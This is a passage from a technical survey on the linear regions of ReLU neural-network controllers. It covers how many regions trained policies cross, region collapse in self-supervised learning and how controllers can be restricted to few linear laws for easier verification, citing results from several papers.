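With training states 2 and −2, for example, the walls are at 0.5 and −0.5. Both groups of neurons are on between them, so the gain near rest is twice the gain outside, although a single gain would fit both examples. Now measure the same states in units four times as large, so that they become 0.5 and −0.5. The walls then pass through the training states, and the controller is linear everywhere between them. Weight decay penalises biases as well as weights, and a wall many units from the origin needs a large bias. The choice of units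 can thus decide whether a controller has one gain over its training range. (All this assumes that the penalty is weak enough for the network to learn anything at all.)

*On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Safran, Vardi and Lee, 2022) gives a limit that doesn't grow with the training set, but for a much simpler problem. The networks have one input and one hidden layer, and they choose between two answers, as a thermostat does. A smaller "teacher" network with r neurons determines the correct answers. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the trained network approaches a function with at most 32r + 67 linear regions, however wide the network is.

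Suppose the correct answer changes three times between −1 and 1, at equal intervals, so that r = 3. The theorem requires about 89,000 neurons for a 90% probability of success. These could cut the line into about 89,000 pieces, but the final function has at most 163. The limit on regions holds for any initialization, provided that training makes the loss small enough at some point. To guarantee this for 100 evenly distributed training examples, the theorem requires starting weights in the hidden layer with a standard deviation above 400 billion. Safran and colleagues call their initialization scheme somewhat unorthodox.

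### Neurons that stop switching

A dead neuron is off for every input in the data, so only weight decay can still change its weights. An always-on neuron continues to learn. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) calls always-on neurons "dormant" and lists both kinds among the suspected causes of loss of plasticity, the gradual loss of the ability to learn new tasks without a fresh set of starting weights. Loss of plasticity is a concern for controllers that keep learning, such as when a robot has to carry a new load. In reinforcement learning, even a single task changes during training, because a better controller visits different states.

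Prakash and colleagues trace the problem to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. An eigenvalue near zero means that the loss hardly curves in that direction, so gradient descent makes little progress along it. They trained a network on a long sequence of image classification tasks and computed the eigenvalues at the start of each new task. Many were clearly positive at task 50, but nearly all had fallen to around zero by task 300. Combining weight decay with a penalty that keeps the hidden features diverse preserved both a broader spread of eigenvalues and the ability to learn in supervised and reinforcement learning tests.

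A controller that is affine over all its training states must show the same symptom. With four state variables and one input, its output Fx + g has only five coefficients, four in F and one in g. Small changes to the weights can affect the output at the training states only through these five numbers, however many weights there are. The Gauss–Newton matrix, which Prakash and colleagues use as a stand-in for the Hessian, therefore has at most five nonzero eigenvalues. A network with a thousand neurons that reproduced LQR perfectly would look collapsed by this measure.

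The eigenvalues of such a controller indicate what further training can achieve, but they aren't enough to judge whether the controller is good. If all the neurons are always on, gradient descent can still adjust the gain until it reaches the best affine fit. If a whole layer is dead, the output is the same constant for every state, and gradient descent can change only that constant.

A neuron can also be dead on the training data but active elsewhere in the operating range. If no training state has a position x₁ above 4, a neuron computing max(0, x₁ − 5) outputs zero on all the training data, but its boundary is still at x₁ = 5.

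### The SimSiam collapse

One of the fastest region collapses on record comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. The self-supervised method SimSiam trains a network to give similar features (the numbers in which it encodes an image) to two altered versions of the same image. The network could trivially meet this goal by giving every image the same features. SimSiam normally avoids this by using a prediction head, a small extra network that predicts the features of one version from those of the other, and by blocking the gradient through the features being predicted.

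In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) removed the prediction head and followed the network for 700 training steps. They counted regions on a plane through three images from different classes and tracked the standard deviation of the features.

| Step | Regions, share of initial number | Spread of features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | already falling rapidly | peak of 0.02 |
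| 150 | about 5% | fluctuating |
| 400 | between 5% and 20% | starts to fall steadily |

The region count thus gave a warning about 250 steps before the spread of the features did. It is uncertain how useful this lead is, because the evidence comes from one reported experiment and the spread may have been low from the start. Researchers usually scale features to unit length before measuring their spread. If Muthivhi and van Zyl did so, features spread evenly over m dimensions would give a value of 1/√m. A value of 0.02 would then correspond to 2,500 dimensions, which is implausible for their network of about 67,000 weights, so the features may already have been bunched together when the regions disappeared.

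### Useful simplicity or failure?

A low region count isn't a sign of failure in itself. With its prediction head in place, SimSiam also ended with relatively few regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl report these results on images of handwritten digits after full training:

| Method | Uses labels | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 12,817 | 88.0% |
| SupCon | yes | 11,349 | 85.6% |
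| Triplet loss | yes | 7,365 | 85.3% |
| SimCLR | no | 4,297 | 83.5% |
| SimSiam | no | 3,653 | 79.2% |
| BYOL | no | 3,730 | 67.7% |
| MoCo | no | 8,731 | 66.4% |

SimCLR came within five percentage points of the classifier's accuracy with a third of the regions. BYOL and SimSiam had almost the same number of regions, but their accuracy differed by more than 11 points. MoCo had twice as many regions and the lowest accuracy. The self-supervised networks that did not collapse also lost regions early in training, so identifying a collapse requires a second measurement even when the count falls.

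De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, suggest that this measurement could be how much information the hidden layers keep about the input and about the target. In their account, a network first fits its training data quickly, then slowly discards details of the input that don't help predict the target. On an arithmetic task, the training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but the network needed about 100,000 to generalise fully. In the healthy case, the hidden layers lose information about the input but keep information about the target. A network that gives every input the same features has lost both. The experiments used transformers with a smooth activation function, which have no exact linear regions, but the distinction also applies to ReLU controllers.

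A controller needs only the information that determines the right control input. Linear feedback with one control input depends on a single combination of the state variables, Kx, so a hidden layer can discard everything else and the network can still compute the input exactly. Patel and Montúfar found that this loss of information often accompanies a fall in region density. They trained a network with 100 inputs and two outputs and measured how many independent input directions each layer passed on. This number fell as local complexity fell, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.985 in the later layers.

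Discarding directions limits how the controller can be corrected later. If the last hidden layer carries only one direction, Karg and Lucia's repair of the output layer can scale the gain but can't change the balance between position and velocity.

Stability checks detect some failed controllers but miss others. If every neuron of the cart controller died and its output settled at zero, the spectral radius would be exactly 1, and the controller would correctly fail the check. If the neuron in the one-neuron loop died, the controller would pass with the largest possible region, because that system comes to rest without control. An engineer would have to inspect the gain, or compare the closed loop's performance with that of the uncontrolled system, to notice that the controller does nothing.

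## How many regions do trained controllers cross?

A controller's predictability depends less on how many regions it has in total than on how many the system's state passes through. Cohan and colleagues found that the states of simulated robots that run, walk and swim crossed thousands of region boundaries per episode. But those tasks have no resting state, and nobody seems to have published the same measurements for controllers that bring a system to rest.

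### Counting crossings along a path

A simulator produces a list of states, one per time step. Cohan and colleagues join each state to the next with a straight segment, (1 − u)x(k − 1) + u·x(k), and follow it as u goes from 0 to 1:

1. On the segment, each first-layer pre-activation is an affine function of u. Mark every value of u where one of them passes through zero.
2. Between two marks the first layer's pattern is fixed, so the second layer's pre-activations are affine in u there. Mark their zeros too.
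3. Continue to the last hidden layer. Every mark is a crossing.

This count is exact, whereas a program that only tests sample points along the segment can miss thin regions.

The cart controller's path from (−0.8, −0.8) makes two crossings and visits two different regions. On the first segment, to (−1.6, 0.8), the pre-activation of neuron p falls from 0.2 to −0.6 and passes through zero a quarter of the way along. On the second segment, to (−0.8, 0.7), the cart crosses the same wall back into the triangle, where it stays.

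Region density is the number of crossings divided by the path's length and by the number of neurons. The cart's whole path is 3.66 units long, so its density is 2/(3 × 3.66), or about 0.18. Density depends on the units of the state. Halving the size of the units would double the path's length and halve the density. The number of crossings would not change, so it is better for comparing tasks.

The count includes regions that the path crosses between two successive states, where the controller never computes a control input. In a run of 1,000 steps, the controller therefore applies at most 1,000 affine laws, even if the path crosses more regions.

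### Robots that run, walk and swim

Cohan and colleagues trained policies for four standard tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer) using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. They used 18 network shapes with one to four hidden layers and 32 to 192 neurons. They trained each shape on each task with five random seeds, for a total of 360 runs of two million steps each.

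They counted region crossings along two kinds of path. The fixed path comes from the fully trained policy, and they counted its crossings in every earlier version of the network. The current path comes from the policy at the point in training being measured.

On the fixed path, crossings rose by about 50% during training. One might have expected much more, since extra regions along the usual path would allow finer control there. Density rose by the same proportion, because the fixed path's length doesn't change. It agreed to within about 30% across all network shapes and was slightly higher in deeper networks. The plotted counts, for networks with 32, 64 and 128 neurons, cover roughly these ranges:

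| Task | Crossings per run, fixed path |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Ant | 5,000 to 25,000 |
| Walker | 2,000 to 8,000 |
| Swimmer | 1,000 to 6,000 |

A HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, so the path crossed roughly 10 to 50 region boundaries per step. The controller may well have applied a different affine law at nearly every step.

The number of crossings on the current path started near zero because an untrained policy hardly moves the robot. It rose quickly as the robot learned to run, then levelled off. The path's length grew even faster, so density fell towards its value on the fixed path. Cohan and colleagues suspect that unstructured early exploration and the starting weights explain the high initial density. Geometry supports the second explanation, because all biases start at zero in this setup and the walls are therefore initially most crowded at the origin of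 the network's input space. A robot that barely moves may spend its whole run in that crowded area.

When the robots took random actions, region density along their paths was in the same range as along the trained policy's path and fell slightly during training. For a HalfCheetah network with two layers of 32 neurons, the plane through three states on the final path contained 1,365 regions before training and 1,467 near the end. Sixty-four straight lines, one per neuron, can cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces, so these counts fit the typical case in Hanin and Rolnick's theory.

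Along infinite straight lines through the origin, the number of crossings per neuron stayed close to 1 throughout training. This is nearly automatic in a network with one hidden layer, because a straight line crosses each neuron's flat boundary once unless it runs parallel to it. Only the result for deeper networks is therefore informative about training.

Cohan and colleagues conclude that these policies improve mainly by adjusting the affine functions they already have, not by adding many regions along the path. They chose networks large enough to learn the tasks, but after two million steps the total reward of the Walker policies still ranged from 683 to 6,066, so some of the measured policies were poor controllers.

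### Other algorithms, a landing task and imitation

They repeated the experiments with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards a policy for acting randomly early in training. They trained 12 network shapes with up to 256 neurons for one million steps. Density was high at first, dropped rapidly and then rose again as it had with PPO. The extra randomness and the different starting weights may explain the early peak. On the fixed path, results were broadly similar across tasks, except for Swimmer.

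LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, has no repeating gait. Crossings on the fixed path again rose gradually, within a range of about 100 to 600 per run. Density on the current path didn't fall this time, because the path stopped growing once the policy converged. The networks that PPO trains to predict future reward developed much like the policies.

Networks trained by behavior cloning, a form of imitation learning, crossed far fewer region boundaries than networks trained with PPO. For each of the 18 network shapes, Cohan and colleagues recorded 500 HalfCheetah runs by a PPO-trained expert and trained a new network of the same shape to copy the expert's actions. They tuned the training so that the copies earned similar rewards. In the plots, the copies crossed up to about 8,000 boundaries per run, compared with 50,000 for PPO, and the general increase in crossings during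 training did not appear.

Shorter paths explain this difference better than larger regions do. The copies' paths were up to about 2,500 units long, while the PPO policies' paths were up to about 30,000. The paper also describes the copies' density as much smaller, but its plots of density on the fixed path range from 0.01 to 0.07 for the copies and from 0.008 to 0.016 for PPO. A robot that runs as well as its expert should move about as far through its state space, so the two experiments may have measured states in different units. If they did, their densities cannot be compared.

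The paper offers two possible reasons for the lower counts. A copy trains on data from the whole task from the start, whereas a reinforcement learner's early paths may shape its regions for the rest of training. The copies also started from different weights, with random biases instead of zeros. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Cohan and colleagues list several limits of their study. Most of their tasks are cyclic, and they tested only two reinforcement learning algorithms. They could not start both algorithms from the same weights, because changing the usual starting weights makes training unstable. They report only the average density of regions along a path, not how that density varies. They also normalise inputs with a running average.

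These policies keep moving between regions, so no single matrix describes their closed loop. But a crossing shows only that a neuron switched on or off. The affine laws on the two sides may differ greatly or hardly at all, and the study does not measure the difference. A controller that crosses 50 boundaries per step could still be close to linear over that step.

### Controllers that come to rest

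A running robot repeats its motion, so it can keep crossing walls forever. Under a regulator, a controller that brings a system to rest, the crossings can stop. If no wall touches the resting state, some small ball around it lies in one region. A state that converges to rest eventually stays inside this ball, so it crosses walls only finitely many times. If a wall passes through the resting state, the crossings may continue forever.

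The earlier one-neuron loop with its wall at x₁ = 1.5 is an extreme case. Starting from (−10, −7.4), the state crosses the wall 30 times in the first 47 steps and never again. Counting crossings over the whole path would make the controller look complicated, even though the state evolves under a single stable matrix from step 47 on.

Karg and Lucia's repaired oscillator controller has a proven limit on wall crossings. Every path from their starting polygon is in the invariant set after six steps, and each step can cross at most ten walls, one for each hidden neuron. So no path can cross more than 60 of these walls, however long it runs. The two layers that limit the input add some more.

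There is little evidence beyond such cases. LunarLander comes closest among the measured tasks, but its totals don't show whether the last part of a landing stays in one region. Vincent and Schwager counted 217 regions across all pendulum angles, speeds up to 180 degrees per second and torques up to 5 newton-metres, but their network was trained to predict the pendulum's motion, not to control it.

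In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Quadratic Regulator Regions*, Fernandez, Togashi and colleagues (2020) trained controllers to swing a pendulum up and balance it. They put a linear region around the upright position before training and actively preserved it, because growing weights and shifting biases can make it collapse. They didn't count crossings or measure how often an ordinary network would lose such a region.

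Better tools now make such measurements easier. *Hyperlyve* lists the regions of deep ReLU networks over 150 times faster than competing programs. It applies this to Lyapunov functions, which must be zero at the resting state and positive everywhere around it. An affine function can't satisfy both conditions, so a ReLU Lyapunov function needs region boundaries that meet at the resting state, whereas a controller works better without boundaries there.

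### Two regions, one law

For one very simple regulator, theory can follow the gains through the whole of training. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, study a system with a single state variable,

x⁺ = ax + bu

The cost is that of LQR, except that each step counts slightly less than the one before. The controller adds a bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer to a linear law that already stabilises the system:

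u = K₀x + Σ v·max(0, wx)

All the neurons switch at x = 0. Those with positive w are on for positive states and those with negative w are on for negative states. So the controller has only two gains, however many neurons it has:

K₁ = K₀ + Σ v·w over the neurons with w > 0, used when x is positive

K₂ = K₀ + Σ v·w over the neurons with w < 0, used when x is negative

As in ordinary LQR, the cheapest controller has one gain, K*, for both sides. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe show that, as long as both gains keep the state shrinking by at least a fixed margin, the extra cost of any other pair is exactly

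R·(d₁(K₁ − K*)² + d₂(K₂ − K*)²)

where R is a positive constant. The numbers d₁ and d₂ measure how much the state moves on each side, as the expected sum of x² there, with later steps again counting less. If the starting states include both positive and negative values, d₁ and d₂ are both positive. The extra cost is then zero only when both gains equal K*.

The theorem concerns policy gradient, here meaning gradient descent on the controller's cost. It requires a wide enough network, a small enough step size, and starting weights that are large in the first layer and small in the second. The optimal law must also stabilise the system. This is a separate condition because discounting future costs can make an unstable law optimal. With high probability over the random starting weights, every controller reached during training then keeps the loop stable. The cost in excess of the optimum shrinks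 by at least a constant factor per training step, and both gains converge to K*.

At the end of training, the network still has two activation regions, but they form a single linear region. The learned law becomes linear in this setting because the optimal law is linear. The starting states don't have to be symmetric, whereas the supervised results on bias-free networks require symmetric data.

The result also shows how crossing counts can mislead. The optimal law multiplies the state at each step by a number with the same sign as a. If a is positive, the state never changes sign, so it never crosses the wall. If a is negative, the state crosses the wall at every step, even though the control law never changes.

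### The preconditioner and the neurons that change sides

Training the weights moves the gains differently from training the gains directly. Let g be the slope of the cost with respect to one of the gains, and η the step size. A gradient step changes each neuron on that side to w − ηgv and v − ηgw, so the product of its weights becomes

wv − ηg(w² + v²) + η²g²wv

Summing over the neurons on the positive side gives

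K₁⁺ = K₁ − ηG₁g₁ + η²(K₁ − K₀)g₁² + e₁

where G₁ is the sum of w² + v² over those neurons. The negative side has the same formula with its own G₂. These two sums form the preconditioner, a pair of factors that rescale the gradient step for each gain. Two networks with the same gains can have different weights and therefore learn at different speeds.

The error term e₁ comes from neurons that change sides. A neuron with positive w moves to the negative side if ηgv is larger than w, which moves its contribution from K₁ to K₂. This can happen only to neurons that start with an unusually small w or unusually large v. The prescribed starting weights make such neurons rare enough that their effect can't cancel the decrease in cost.

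The stability proof uses the direction of the gradient. Without the error term, each new value of a + bK is a weighted average of its old value and a target at least as close to zero as a + bK*. A weighted average of two stable values is stable, and the conditions keep the error too small to push a + bK out of the stable range.

In the main experiment a = 1.1, b = 0.1 and K₀ = −1.05, so the initial law multiplies the state by 0.995 per step and barely stabilises the system. With the paper's cost weights, the formulas give K* = −8.18, which multiplies the state by 0.28 per step. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe compared ReLU networks with a linear controller and with a controller whose two gains they trained directly, all at a step size of 0.0005. The ReLU networks reduced their extra cost fastest, and their width made little difference. With 500 neurons, some neurons changed sides, but only in the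 first training step.

The network learns faster partly because its gains change in larger steps. G₁ and G₂ start at about 5, which makes these steps about five times as large as those of the directly trained controller. A directly trained controller with a larger step size might therefore catch up.

The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover this experiment, because the paper's bound on the gradient limits the step size for this system to about 0.00002, and the experiment used 25 times that. The runs suggest that the theorem's conditions are much stricter than necessary. In a second experiment, on systems that are stable without control, the ReLU controllers kept a positive stability margin throughout, and small initial margins grew quickly.

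The theorem doesn't cover biases, deeper networks, systems with several state variables, constraints or noise. It also assumes exact gradients from a known model, while most reinforcement learning estimates gradients from trial runs. Biases matter most for the number of regions, because they would allow boundaries away from x = 0 and more than two gains. With several state variables, even a bias-free controller can have many gains.

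### Outside the training range

Counting regions along a trained path gives little information about states far beyond it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks*, studied this problem with a double integrator, a mass that moves along a line and has to stop at position 0. The controller sets an acceleration between −5 and 5. Most of their networks had no biases and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

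Far from the origin, nearly every first-layer tanh unit is close to −1 or 1, so the output depends almost entirely on the state's direction, not its distance from the origin. The trained networks behaved much like bang-bang controllers, applying full acceleration in opposite directions on either side of an essentially straight line through the origin. Zhang and colleagues found such lines with four reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and SAC.

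The fastest possible controller also switches between full acceleration and full braking, but along a curve. From rest, it accelerates for half the distance and brakes for the other half:

| Start | Where braking should begin | Speed there | Speed divided by remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 7.1 | 1.41 |
| −20 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| −40 | −20 | 14.1 | 0.71 |

A straight switching line fixes the ratio in the last column, so it can be right for only one starting distance. A controller with the ideal line for a start at −10 brakes far too late from −40. It starts braking at −11.9, when the mass has a speed of 16.8 and needs 28.1 units to stop, so the mass overshoots the target by about 16. A controller with the ideal line for −40 brakes too early from −10, and the mass creeps towards the target. Zhang and colleagues saw both behaviors in their trained networks.

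A bias-free ReLU network extrapolates differently because its output does not level off, but the difference largely disappears once a motor reaches its limit. The applied input is then at one limit or the other except near the states where the network's output is zero. In a bias-free ReLU network, those states form straight rays from the origin. Clipped linear feedback also switches along a straight line, so a single linear law with an input limit would overshoot in the same way.

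Zhang and colleagues briefly tested ReLU networks with biases and again found straight switching lines, in both a successful policy and a failed one. They couldn't predict the lines' directions from the first-layer weights. Hanin and Rolnick's scaling argument explains why the lines are straight far from the origin.

Few of the possible lines have much effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues rate each first-layer unit by how much the output changes across its line. In a small network they built by hand, crossing one of the two lines changed the acceleration by only 0.07. In a trained network with 32 first-layer units, crossing the most important line changed it by 9.15 out of a possible 10. A similar rating for ReLU controllers, based on the change in gain at each wall, would show which of the thousands of crossings on a HalfCheetah path affect the control law.

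Some failed tanh policies had dead zones, sets of states where position, velocity and acceleration all have the same sign. A mass in a dead zone speeds up as it moves away from the target. The zone is a cone that widens with distance, and a mass that enters it never returns. The runaway cart also speeds away without returning, but its controller is a ReLU network, which by then applies a single linear law.

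## How can a controller be made to use few regions, and what is lost?

Ordinary training doesn't limit the number of regions. The HalfCheetah policies of Cohan and colleagues, for example, crossed 10 to 50 boundaries per time step. An engineer who wants fewer regions can penalise boundaries during training, delete them from the finished network, or build the controller from a fixed number of linear laws. The loss in performance depends on the task, because the best controller for a system with limits usually needs more than one law.

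### Penalising neurons that switch between nearby states

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, introduce a training penalty called activation pattern alignment. For each training state x, the program adds random noise to make a nearby copy x̃, and runs both through the network. A neuron with pre-activation f then contributes

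min(f(x)·f(x̃), 0) / min([f(x)·f(x̃)], −ε)

where ε is a small constant, 0.0001 in their experiments. The square brackets mark a number that the training program treats as fixed when it computes the gradient. The full penalty adds up these terms over all hidden neurons, averages over the states in the batch, and multiplies the result by a strength α.

If the neuron is on for both copies or off for both, the product is positive and the term is zero. If the neuron switches, the numerator and denominator are the same negative number (unless the product is tiny), so the term is 1. The penalty therefore counts the neurons that switch between the two copies. Gradient descent can't minimize a plain count, because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The penalty has a usable gradient because the denominator is held constant when the gradient is computed, while the numerator is still differentiated.

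For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x − 0.5) has a pre-activation of −0.05 for a state at 0.45 and 0.1 for a noisy copy at 0.6. The product of the two is −0.005. The slope of the penalty term is −10 with respect to the bias and −3 with respect to the weight. A gradient step of size 0.005 (much larger than in real training) raises the bias from −0.5 to −0.45 and the weight from 1 to 1.015. This moves the wall from 0.5 to 0.443, past the state at 0.45. The state and its copy are now on the same side, so the penalty is zero.

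The number of neurons that switch nearly equals the number of walls crossed by the short segment between x and x̃, so the penalty acts directly on region density. It does not affect a neuron when x and x̃ are on the same side of its wall. Yang and colleagues say this is why accuracy falls only slightly.

Yang and colleagues applied the penalty to networks that help to prove a controller safe, not to the controllers themselves, most of which were linear laws with input limits. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A dynamics network predicts the system's next state. A value network marks a set of states as safe, and a mixed-integer linear program checks that the set is forward-invariant and respects the limits. They estimated the number of linear pieces by counting the distinct activation patterns at a million random states.

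Alignment cut the pieces of the dynamics networks about fivefold and those of the value networks about fourfold. Weight decay increased the number of pieces in the dynamics networks and reduced it in the value networks. It also cost more accuracy than alignment did. The last three columns give the time in seconds for the final proof on each task:

| Task | State variables | No penalty | Weight decay | Alignment |
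|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 30 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 2,598 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 202 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Planar drone | 4 | over 2 hours | 141 | 2.9 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | over 2 hours | 133 | 172 |
| Point mass | 4 | 1,217 | 61 | 48 |
| Robot dog | 5 | over 2 hours | 1,044 | 312 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 178 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

The two-hour limit covered the whole cycle of retraining and checking. Alignment was fastest on six tasks and weight decay on three.

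Stronger alignment reduces accuracy. The number of linear pieces in the dynamics networks fell quickly as α rose to 0.001, and beyond about 0.01 their prediction error grew at an increasing rate. For the value networks, a stronger penalty reduced the share of truly safe states that the network marked as safe. With the recommended strength and two further techniques, this share still ranged from 40% for the robot arm to 96% for the pendulum. A controller trained with the penalty could lose accuracy wherever its control law has to bend, such as near an input limit, because the penalty pushes region boundaries away from the states there too.

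### Why weight decay gives conflicting results

Patel and Montúfar derived a bound on local complexity that falls as weight decay gets stronger, but Yang and colleagues found more linear regions in their dynamics networks with weight decay than without. The results differ partly because they use different measures. Shrinking a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor lowers its contribution to local complexity near the boundary where it switches on or off, but doesn't move that boundary, so the number of activation patterns stays the same.

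The settings must matter as well as the measures, because Yang and colleagues used the same count for both kinds of network and weight decay had opposite effects on them. Patel and Montúfar's logarithmic bound applies to classifiers that already fit their training data, while Yang and colleagues trained networks to predict numbers and used only one decay strength, 0.001. They also normalised the data for the dynamics networks. If weight decay shrinks the biases faster than the weights, the boundaries between regions move towards the centre of such data and cut more of the state space. This might explain the increase in regions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it.

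Two other experiments used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* found that the penalty raised the average number of regions from 6,717 to 8,560 in networks that approximate a hilly function of two inputs. In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) applied the penalty to a controller for a running half-cheetah. With weak penalties, the controller used about 960 different linear laws in an episode of 1,000 steps. A stronger penalty reduced the number to 917, and a penalty ten times stronger than that reduced it to a single law, which earned almost no reward.

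Penalties on weight size are therefore an unreliable way to reduce regions, but they make proofs faster. A solver took 10 seconds to optimise the networks with 8,560 regions, compared with 147 seconds for those with 6,717. Weight decay also sped up the proof on all nine of Yang and colleagues' tasks, even where it added pieces to the dynamics networks. This is probably because smaller weights narrow the bounds on each neuron, so the solver can determine whether more neurons are active or inactive before it has to branch.

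### Deleting walls from a finished network

The region-reduction method changes a trained network without retraining it. It runs a large sample of inputs through the network and records how often each neuron is on. Then it works in three stages:

1. If a neuron is on for at most 10% of the sample, lower its bias until it is always off, and delete it. Skip the neuron if the required shift exceeds 30% of the range of its pre-activation.
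2. If two neurons in a layer have almost proportional outputs, apart from a constant, merge them into one.
3. If a neuron is on for at least 90% of the sample, raise its bias until it is always on, and treat it as linear. The same limit on the shift applies.

After each change, the method adjusts the biases of the next layer to cancel the average error.

This last correction can shift a controller's resting position. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a neuron with output weight 1 computes max(0, x − 0.9). It is on for 5% of the inputs, and its average output over all inputs is 0.0025. The method deletes the neuron and adds 0.0025 to the output bias. The neuron contributed nothing at x = 0, so the compressed controller now has an offset of 0.0025 at rest. In the cart loop, this offset would move the resting position by 0.005, and the engineer would have to repair the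 last layer again after compression.

A neuron that is rarely on may be the one that handles rare and dangerous states, so the sample should include such states.

On the hilly test function, the method removed 16% of the regions. The share of the variation that the network explained fell from 99.97% to 98.75%, and the solving time fell from 147 to 49 seconds. But computing tighter bounds for the original network also cut the time to 49 seconds, without changing the function the network computes. Using both methods cut it to 20 seconds.

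The benefit was larger for deep networks. For a model of biomass gasification with eight hidden layers, the solver failed to finish within two hours on any of the five original networks. It solved all five compressed versions in about two and a half minutes each, including compression time. When three such models formed part of a larger design problem for aviation fuel, compression cut the solving time by 40% to 50%, but two problems no longer had a solution, probably because the predicted shares of the products added up to slightly more than one. A controller that has to respect a hard limit could fail in the same way after a change that seems to have little effect on average.

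### Choosing from a short list of laws

Another option is to train a smaller network, which Wabartha and Pineau tested on the half-cheetah with soft actor-critic. Large networks earned a return of about 800. Networks small enough to use fewer than 100 laws per episode barely exceeded 600, and those with a single layer of four neurons used 4 to 10 laws and earned about 400. A network with 32 neurons trained to imitate a large expert failed at the task.

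Their own design, HyperCombinator, separates the laws from the choice between them. A selector network gives each law i a score at the current state, and the controller applies the law with the highest score:

u = tanh(Kᵢx + b)

Each law has its own matrix Kᵢ, but they all share the constant b. The smooth function tanh keeps the input between −1 and 1. A hard choice has no slope, so training adjusts the selector using the slope of a smooth approximation. A bonus for using all the laws keeps the selector from always choosing the same one.

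On 23 simulated control tasks, after one million training steps, the average normalised scores (leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs) were:

| Controller | Score |
|---|---|
| HyperCombinator, 8 laws | 0.81 |
| HyperCombinator, 64 laws | 0.85 |
| Ordinary network | 0.87 |

With eight laws, the controller beat the ordinary network or came within 3% of it on 57% of the tasks. On the half-cheetah and some humanoid tasks, it was ahead early in training, but the ordinary network had caught up or overtaken it after five million steps. On a walking task, the controller earned a return above 900 with four laws, improved with more laws up to 128, and did worse with 256.

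A four-neuron network and a HyperCombinator with eight laws both use fewer than a dozen laws, but on the half-cheetah the HyperCombinator's reward was about twice as high. Its advantage probably comes from the selector, which has three layers of 1,024 neurons and can produce very complicated borders between the areas where different laws apply. One law may apply in many separate parts of the state space, so a controller with eight laws can have thousands of linear regions. An engineer can read all eight laws in a minute, but a proof still has to establish which law applies where.

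Unlike an ordinary ReLU network's output, the output can also jump at a border. In a test with 100 consecutive random inputs, the HyperCombinator lost no more reward than the ordinary network, so the jumps did not make it noticeably fragile. All the laws share the constant b, so they agree at the origin. If b is zero and the selector makes the same choice throughout a neighbourhood of the origin, the controller follows one law there, apart from the slight curvature of tanh.

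### One law per box

In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues fix the region borders before training. Their tool, LinCon, divides the state space into a grid of boxes. A network receives only the limits of the current box and returns the coefficients of a linear law. Since every state in a box produces the same coefficients, the engineer can read off one law per box after training and discard the network.

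The controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary networks, and training took 6% to 30% longer. Tian and colleagues started with a single box and refined the grid until the controller reached a set reward:

| Task | State variables | Linear laws needed | Constant inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Second benchmark | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 16 | 254 |
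| Drone | 12 | 1 | 412 |

The last column shows how many boxes the task takes if the controller applies one fixed input in each box. A single linear law was enough to fly the simulated drone to its goal.

Verification with LinCon was up to 55 times faster than with Polar and up to 438 times faster than with Verisig 2.0. Those two tools analysed ordinary networks trained for the same tasks. For the drone, LinCon computed the reachable states for 15 time steps in 18 minutes, while the other tools completed two steps in two hours. These proofs cover a small set of starting states and a limited time, so they don't establish stability. The trained controllers also differed between the tools, so part of the speed-up may come from paths that were easier to analyse.

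The grid needs some care around the target, because the control laws can disagree where its borders meet. Tian and colleagues print the four laws for a system with ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³ and ẋ₂ = u, on a grid whose borders cross at the origin. At the origin, the four laws give inputs of −0.17, −0.20, −0.28 and −0.30. At (0, 1), the input jumps from −2.07 to −2.24 across the border. The first law has a resting point at about (−0.094, −0.001), very close to the border x₂ = 0, so a tiny push is enough to switch the controller to another law.

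An odd number of boxes along each axis would put the origin in the middle of a box, and the engineer would know the size of the equilibrium region before training. Using three boxes per axis instead of two takes nine boxes instead of four for two state variables, and 81 instead of 16 for four. With twelve state variables, just two boxes per axis make 4,096, so the method is practical only for tasks that need few divisions.

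### Why the best law has several pieces

For a linear system with a quadratic cost and no limits, a single gain is optimal, so restricting the controller to one law costs nothing. Limits change this. Vega, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end QP-based policies*, study controllers that solve a quadratic programme at each step, as MPC does for such systems:

minimise ½zᵀHz + (Fx + q)ᵀz subject to Gz ≤ h

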